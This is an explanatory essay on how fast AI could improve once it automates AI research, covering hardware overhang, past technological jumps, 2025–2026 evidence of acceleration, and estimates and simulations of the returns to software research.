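A hardware overhang is existing computing power, beyond what a new AI system needs, that its owners can give to the system immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) says that with such an overhang, there are probably a great many powerful AIs as soon as there is one. If hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, the first powerful AI is expensive to run and stays rare.

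The best-known argument about overhang, from Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), concerns timing. It starts from a forecast that Solomonoff, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec all made in some version. They expected computers as powerful as the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and this cheap hardware to lead to human-level AI within another two, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to AI, because people could have fast computers without knowing how to program human-level AI.

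Sandberg (2010) took this criticism seriously in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of their talk. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected that software progress might have to happen in a fixed order, with each experiment waiting for the results of the last. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't do better than 1,000 people working for ten.

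How much hardware will be left over, then, when the first human-level AI runs? Shulman and Sandberg's answer depends on which input was scarce:

- If hardware was scarce, developers will build the AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. It will use nearly all of that machine, leaving little room for more copies or faster ones. Growth from then on follows the growth of hardware.
- If software was scarce, hardware will have kept improving for years past the level that a human-level AI needs. When the missing insight arrives, developers can immediately run many copies, or a bigger and faster version, and the rise is sharp.

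Suppose one copy of an AI needs 1,000 units of computing power, and the largest affordable machine doubles in capacity every two years. If the software is ready when the machine reaches 1,000 units, developers can run one copy at first, two after two years and 32 after ten. If the software comes twenty years later, they can run 1,024 copies on the first day.

So takeoff should be gradual if human-level AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) arrives early, and sudden if it arrives late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses the same link between timing and speed to argue for building AI soon.

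AI labs in 2026 look much more like the first case. They already use most of the computing power they can get, and there is no large stock of idle machines that a better program could run on. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, growth after human-level AI would at first be only as fast as growth in the supply of chips, unless AI also made the software more efficient.

But they assume that running a single AI takes up most of the hardware. With today's systems, training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Say a laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months, and each copy of the finished model runs on 10 chips. On the day training ends, the laboratory can run 10,000 copies. It has an overhang even though none of its chips was ever idle, but using it delays training the next model.

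Chips that serve customers are harder to classify. They fit the definition of an overhang, because they already exist and a laboratory could quickly switch many of them to research, but they also earn the money that pays for new chips. By turning away all its customers, a laboratory that uses half its computing to serve them could at most double its research computing, and one that uses 90 percent could at most multiply it by ten. With our earlier value of 0.6 for duplicated effort, research would go about 1.5 times as fast in the first case and 4 times as fast in the second. We would count this as an overhang, but it's small beside the thousandfold one in the late-software example, and a laboratory can use it only once.

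### A much more efficient kind of AI

A software breakthrough could create a large overhang even if every chip is busy, because each chip would suddenly do far more. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a detailed case for this in 2025. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI to get there. He guesses that a human-level version would need about one gaming graphics chip to train and run, and a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022.

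Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans used the same brain to survive on the savannah and later to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful, fairly simple way of learning that nobody has found yet. Once a system that learns this way does something impressive that language models can't, he expects reaching superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 more person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough to get there.

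This kind of foom does not depend on Good's feedback loop. Byrnes thinks AI would speed up its own development towards the end, but that this would only shorten an already short period.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though companies with billions to spend haven't found it. He says simple, valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did, and a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick answer. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians and AI proved it in November 2026. The proof doesn't weaken his point about long delays, but it does bear on his prediction that language models would remain everyday research tools, comparable to a search engine. Their recent work in mathematics goes well beyond that.

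A better objection from critics is that an inefficient version would come before the efficient one. Developers would run it on a huge cluster of chips, perhaps combined with a language model, and get much of the benefit early. One critic expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Byrnes thinks the early versions would attract little attention, because language models could already do the same things. By the time the new kind of AI did something new, most of the work of developing it would be done.

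He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took very little more. The critic estimates that going from skilled to far beyond human level would need 30 to 300 times as much computing. How hard that is to get depends on the starting point. If the first skilled version runs on one gaming chip, as Byrnes believes, 300 times as much computing would fit in a modest computer room. If it needs one of the world's largest clusters, no cluster 300 times as powerful exists yet, and developers would have to wait years for the chips or find more efficient software.

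Another argument for gradual progress is that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. The brain's algorithm must therefore be a collection of separately useful parts, and researchers should be able to benefit from them one at a time. But people who copy a finished design may not get the parts in a useful order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

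The brain is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. The jump Byrnes describes depends on what a half-finished version of such a learning system could do, and the brain is much weaker evidence about that.

### Automating the last human steps

A jump could also come without spare chips or a new kind of AI. The tasks that people still do limit research as a whole, and this limit rises fastest when few of those tasks are left. In the earlier example, the limit was 100 times the all-human output when 90 percent of the tasks were automated and 10,000 times when 99 percent were. Once AI takes over the last human task, the pace depends on computers and experiments instead of people.

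Whether this produces a jump depends on how AI takes over the last steps. If it takes them over one at a time, research speeds up steeply but continuously. If they all require the same missing skill, such as judging which experiments are worth running, a modest improvement in that skill could let AI take over all of them at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the gradual version, in which AI that helps write code speeds up research a little, later systems speed it up more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of the work. It also describes an alternative in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

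Anthropic, which develops Claude, provides some evidence on how much the remaining human work limits the gains from automating the rest. Its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The extra code might be worth less than the old code, for example if people now test many ideas they would previously have dismissed as not worth the effort.

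Research can speed up a lot before AI takes over every step. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this possibility. By METR's estimate, the company's models were improving about twice as fast by October as before, although AI had not yet done major model-training work on its own. This suggests that research has sped up in stages so far, but it doesn't rule out a jump at the end, when each remaining human step slows research the most.

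### Whether a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case against jumps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Competition makes this likely. If a company could raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

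Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even his "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history.

Yudkowsky goes through the essay almost line by line in a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that powerful technologies nearly always have precursors, but he disputes that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. No cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin, and chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours, don't have spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also returns to the nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently when each neutron produces 1.001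 new ones instead of 0.999. He says an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before one that is great at it, but perhaps only a month or an hour before.

Christiano had already tried to explain why the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans need not be repeated in AI. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build spaceships, he argued, so it could stumble on that ability suddenly. AI developers, however, want useful systems. If general intelligence is very useful, they will in his view accept a slow and expensive version of it early on, and AI will pass through a long stage of being general but weak. Yudkowsky replies that evolution got from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to humans without adding many genes, so a small change in design must be able to bring a wide range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

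They also disagree about how AI would affect the economy. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from changing world output much, however capable it was.

Events since 2021 have given both Christiano and Yudkowsky some support. As Christiano's argument would predict, companies have sold weaker AI systems at every stage, and language models were writing useful code long before they could do much AI research. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, even though AI can now do work that few people in 2021 expected so soon. This fits Yudkowsky's view that AI's abilities can far outpace its economic effect. It also makes Christiano's prediction about output a poor test of whether those abilities jump. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

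### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides appeal to history, and the research group AI Impacts tried to count past jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends, including building height, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. The group extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured how many years early each new record came. A record at least 100 years early counted as a large jump. Grace called a jump robust if it was also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

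Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Some of the large ones show how differently a trend can continue afterwards:

| Event | The jump | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 62.5 metres tall, when the record had taken 7,000 years to rise from 5 to 13 | 146.5 metres within about a century, then nothing taller for nearly 4,000 years |
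| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship | Some forty years before anyone built a larger one, on many measures |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times as fast as the fastest liner | Aircraft kept getting faster |
| A new class of superconductors, 1987 | Worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, up from about 30 | About 125 degrees by 1988 |

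AI Impacts (2015) puts the 1919 flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend in military transport, and the second transatlantic telegraph cable 1,335 years ahead of the trend in sending messages. Such estimates depend heavily on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years early measured against an exponential or a straight line, but only 11 to 13 years early if the right comparison is the faster-than-exponential growth of warships.

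About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. That is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends because they appeared to have jumps. Jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. Chess progress was so smooth that a result four years ahead of trend stands out.

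The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Aircraft then improved for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing, because none of them could fly far enough. When one could, the record reflected all those years of improvement in speed at once. AI research could jump in the same way if systems get better at most of the work for years before they can complete a whole project alone.

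Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check. The pyramids and the Great Eastern are counterexamples. In both cases people built something far larger than anything before it and then had little reason, or perhaps little ability, to go further.

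### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI progress already shows one fairly clear acceleration. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct results. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

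Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

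METR's time horizon for AI tasks shows a similar pattern. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that it has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from a little over threefold. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of laboratories' computing. While that share is small, a laboratory can multiply it several times without buying more chips, though not indefinitely. This is a kind of overhang inside the laboratory, and growth would speed up while it was being used up, then slow down.

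Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, looked more like a jump in level. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic seemed to have made half a year's normal progress in two months. Its earlier models had gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch's index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

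These jumps are small by the standards of AI Impacts, which counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the old rate. But AI was already improving so fast that ten years of progress would be 136 points, more than twenty times the size of this jump. A jump could therefore be far too small to count in that study and still matter a great deal.

Some of the most striking results also overstate the change. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. *How good is Mythos?* notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the earlier trend. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Anthropic may have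 made one unusually big investment in size, bringing forward gains it would otherwise have made later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged at the time that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

If Mythos Preview had been only a one-off jump, Anthropic's progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks to produce it. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave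 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up fell to a factor of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

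The same data can show both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is one commenter's reading of a few points, but Epoch found the same pattern for reasoning models, and Grace found it in older technologies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much further AI can improve its own software.

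Steady improvement in AI could explain even the most dramatic apparent jump in its capability, the mathematics results of October and November 2026. In those two months, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and played a part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof either works or it doesn't, and people don't announce one that is nine-tenths finished. Suppose most famous open problems lie between 95 and 105 on some scale of difficulty, and AI's ability rises steadily by 5 points a month. AI would solve few or none of them until its ability reached 95, and then most of them over the next two months, with no change in its rate of improvement.

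## How far AI could improve its own software on fixed hardware

Suppose a laboratory hands all its research to AI and never receives another chip. It can still improve its software: the design of the neural network, the training method and data, and the programs that let a trained model use tools. Each improvement lets the laboratory run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they look for the next improvement.

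In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their scenario starts when AI can do all the work of AI research, from choosing the research question to training the successor. Soon afterwards, they argue, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump. It would then speed up if r, the returns to software research, is above 1, and slow down if r is below 1.

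### Estimating r from past research

This loop has never run without people, so all estimates of r come from years when people did the research. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software efficiency and the number of researchers grew in several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, with r between 1 and 4. In their model, AI that automated its own development could then produce far more advanced systems within months.

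The answer varies with the field. Tadepalli collects these estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant field, and the only one whose range lies entirely above 1. But all such figures are hard to interpret because the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose software becomes 3.5 times as efficient in a year, while the research staff's output grows 1.6-fold and the computing they use grows fourfold. If the staff deserve all the credit, r is about 2.7. If 40 percent of the credit belongs to the extra computing, which would stop growing in this scenario, r is 0.9. The same data can therefore support an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how one divides the credit.

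Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this and several other differences between the past and a laboratory run by AI. They start from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and adjust it step by step:

| Consideration | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | starting point | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
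| Models improve after initial training too, for example through fine-tuning | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | a judgement | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines that allow new methods | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen between now and about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 comes from comparing two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling every 16 months, but it held the level of performance fixed and so left out methods that only help at larger scales.

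The final figure is close to the starting one only because large corrections nearly cancel. The upward corrections alone would raise r to 4, and the downward ones alone would lower it to about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden use nearly the same range, 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. We would treat that median as a summary of several judgement calls based on one measurement.

### Simulating what follows full automation

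To find out how much progress such values of r would produce, Davidson and Houlden simulate a company on the day its research becomes fully automatic. They suppose 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person but thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking as before but the same number of chips.

Progress speeds up by less than 900 times because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the computing power for experiments. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5. If software and hardware each account for half of that progress, a fivefold overall speed-up means a tenfold speed-up in software. Asking the same researchers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, gave 28. The standard research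 equation gives 15, which is a factor of 2.8 from the extra copies multiplied by 5.5 from the faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden give a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The full list of inputs is short:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
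| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace from doubling the AI workforce | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The ceiling depends on guesses about how much more efficient training could become than human learning, and Davidson and Houlden call it their most uncertain input. They ran many simulations, drawing values at random from their estimated ranges. AI made more than three years of progress within one year in about 60 percent of the runs, and more than ten years of progress in about 20 percent. In roughly 40 percent of the runs, it made three years of progress in four months.

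A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software combined. AI took three years to go from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, an early reasoning model. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of a top expert would then have 30 million well above that level.

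On these results, AI progress could easily be three times as fast as now over a whole year and might be more than ten times as fast. Progress thirty times as fast would need a new kind of AI, or a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away. This is slower than the transitions of days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible, but much faster than Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect. According to Davidson and Houlden, both doubt that an explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of software progress.

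### The simulation by hand

The simulation itself is simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. Software had recently been doubling every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each round then has four steps:

1. Double the software.
2. Add the length of this doubling to the clock.
3. Multiply the length by $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ to get the length of the next doubling. Here $p$ is the last input in the table above, with a median of 0.3.
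4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

For step 4 we need the number of doublings before the ceiling. The median distance is eleven orders of magnitude, or eleven years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. One year of overall progress corresponds to two years of software progress, which is eight doublings, so the ceiling is 88 doublings away. (Eleven orders of magnitude would normally be only 37 doublings. But the simulation counts as a doubling anything that helps research as much as twice the number of copies would, and a twofold gain in training efficiency counts for more than that because it also makes each copy smarter.)

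If r starts at 0.7, the multiplier in step 3 is 1.09, so the second doubling takes 9 percent longer than the first. If r starts at 1.2, the multiplier is 0.97, and the second doubling is 3 percent shorter. Repeating the steps gives this:

| Doubling | Length, r = 0.7 | Finished after | Length, r = 1.2 | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| 6th | 18 days | 3 months | 10 days | 2 months |
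| 11th | 33 days | 7 months | 9 days | 4 months |
| 16th | 2 months | 15 months | 9 days | 5 months |
| 21st | 5 months | 33 months | 9 days | 6 months |
| 31st | 3 years | 16 years | 12 days | 10 months |
| 41st | 51 years | 200 years | 27 days | 16 months |

With r at 1.2, the acceleration is slight. The doubling time falls from 11 days to a little under 9, then returns to 11 by the thirtieth doubling. Because the doublings stay short for most of a year, the company completes 35 in the first twelve months, or about 4.4 years of overall progress.

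With r at 0.7, software completes 14 doublings, or about 1.8 years of progress. Growth slows from the second doubling on and returns to the old pace of one doubling every three months after about 21 months. People living through this would probably remember a capability jump followed by a return to normal. Even so, software passes the one order of magnitude that Erdil and Barnett allow (eight doublings) in a little over four months.

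With r still at 1.2, an initial speed-up of 2 yields 9 doublings in the first year, or about 1.1 years of progress. A speed-up of 32, the most optimistic value, yields 53 doublings, or 6.7 years. So at the median r and the median ceiling, even the most optimistic initial speed-up does not produce ten years of progress in one year. The runs that reach ten years need a higher starting r, a more distant ceiling, or both.

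A weakness of the simulation is that full automation arrives all at once. If progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimates, then an eightfold speed-up over the pace of 2020 to 2024 leaves only a fourfold jump, and the AI systems of 2026 are already finding improvements that would otherwise be left for later ones. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which automation is gradual and another in which the company must train each new generation from scratch, and they report that the broad conclusion held in both. They also assume that nobody pauses the process to check for safety or wait for legal advice.

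### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion are that AI becomes efficient fast enough and takes over human tasks fast enough. To check whether AI meets both, he uses recent data to estimate a separate return for each.

The efficiency estimate compares two growth rates. Tadepalli pools four measurements and finds that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance. The most direct measurement uses the prices of openly available models that reach a given score on a graduate-level science test. Staff at leading laboratories have meanwhile grown about 2.4-fold a year. The estimated return is 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A factor of 2 would be just enough to keep growth steady.

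Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Judging by how long skilled people take to do METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that humans still do, leaving about 6 percent after three doublings. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1.

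Both central estimates are above 1, so at face value an explosion happens. But when Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, the outcomes split almost evenly:

| Which condition holds | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data about how AI developed in the past. In the typical draw, the lower of the two returns is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1.

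The rate of efficiency progress is the most useful thing to measure. The share of draws that produce an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else together, but existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

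The capability estimate of 3.45 seems less secure than the figure suggests, because it assumes that an AI able to do METR's tasks of a given length can do any research task of that length. Research may also need abilities that these tasks do not test, which is Ord's worry about the time horizon. If so, humans could keep doing an important share of the work however long the horizon gets.

The model also counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing that trains new models or runs experiments. A shortage of either could hold research back even if both returns were well above 1. So 49 percent probably overstates the chance of an explosion, at least if Tadepalli's ranges for the other inputs are reasonable.

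### Self-amplification that ends by itself

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r only falls. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes a loop that can strengthen before it weakens. He calculates a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

$$R = \frac{\text{gain in research from better AI} \times \text{share that reaches the next system}}{\text{rate at which progress gets harder}}$$

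As with *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor, the effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if it is below. But here the parts of R can change over time. Much of what AI contributes today is lost, for example because nobody has time to check its results or an idea fails at a larger scale. Burtsev assumes that half the potential gain gets through at present and that nearly all of it will once AI is more capable, which raises R. Approaching a limit makes each further step harder, which eventually lowers R again. Self-amplification therefore ends on its own, as long as the limit stays fixed. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another burst.

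Burtsev places human-level AI halfway between today and the limit, and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there. His four scenarios differ only in the gain. In this table, the peak values of R follow from his formula:

| Scenario | Gain | Peak R | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 years | 96 years | 72 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 years | 74 years | 53 years |
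| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 13 years | 25 years | 12 years |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 years | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 years | 5 years | 5 months |

Burtsev set the first row so that human-level AI arrives in 2050, following surveys of experts, and no one has measured the gain, so the dates are not forecasts. The comparison between rows is more informative. In the weak scenario, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches human level, yet the wait for superintelligence falls from 96 years to 25. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches both human level and superintelligence while R is still above 1. Feedback shortens the time from human-level AI to superintelligence much more than the time to human-level AI, so two people could nearly agree on when human-level AI arrives but disagree by decades on when superintelligence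 follows.

Spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress in this model without changing R. R is therefore hard to infer from a graph of AI capabilities, because a laboratory with R below 1 can progress quickly by spending heavily, and progress can look ordinary when R has just passed 1. The time an improvement takes to feed back into research, which Burtsev sets at half a year, also limits the pace. Even with R at 2 and unlimited effort, a small lead could at most double every six months.

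The self-improvement loop could also run across several companies. In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories that each have R below 1 is self-amplifying as a whole if they learn a great deal from each other. The group gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while laboratories that keep their results mostly to themselves take 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. If this is right, Hanson's point that useful improvements come from a large community does not count against an intelligence explosion, and might only mean that no single project would own it.

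### The sceptics

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, thinks AI can help improve itself but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three requirements for an explosion: models must keep producing better models in a closed loop, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and friction must not build up. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

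Lambert's most concrete argument is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An AI agent can already run experiments by itself to lower a model's error on a test. But people do not always find a model with lower error more useful, and getting better at many tasks does not necessarily make a model better at designing experiments. Lambert writes that the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where a gain in one area can easily damage another.

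He also invokes the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is incomplete as an objection to an explosion, because every estimate of r already allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers getting in each other's way as their numbers grow. Listing these effects doesn't show that they are strong enough to bring r below 1. Lambert's point about narrow automation is stronger, because estimates of r from human researchers assume that AI can do everything those researchers did. In Burtsev's terms, Lambert is predicting that the share of the gain that reaches the next system will stay low.

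The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On the same scale as r, where 1 is the threshold, that puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2. Naam points to sharply diminishing returns and to the exponentially growing resources that laboratories need to keep up their pace. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same.

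Naam's figure is far below the other estimates, though part of the gap may exist because they measure different things. Davidson and Houlden's r describes a laboratory in which AI does all the research. While people still do most of it, an improvement in AI adds much less to the total research effort. If AI supplied a sixth of the effective research effort, a loop that would have an r of 1.2 after full automation would have a strength of about 0.2 today. Naam's figure would then be correct for now but of little use for predicting the loop's strength after full automation. But he argues that even a fully autonomous loop need not run away, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why the loop should strengthen so much as AI takes over the last human tasks.

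One of Naam's supporting arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration, soon became outdated. He made it in September, and METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November. Cotra points to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said that it might meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. Mowshowitz adds that a doubling by this date is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff that many people considered extreme when it appeared.

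That is good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that r is above 1. In the hand calculation, progress became eight times as fast on the first day whether r was 0.7 or 1.2. A doubling of pace could likewise be the start of compounding or a one-time gain from tools that everyone has now adopted. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which Lambert expects AI to do well. Lorica also reports METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Showing that progress compounds would require the pace to keep rising over several generations of models without a matching rise in staff or chips.

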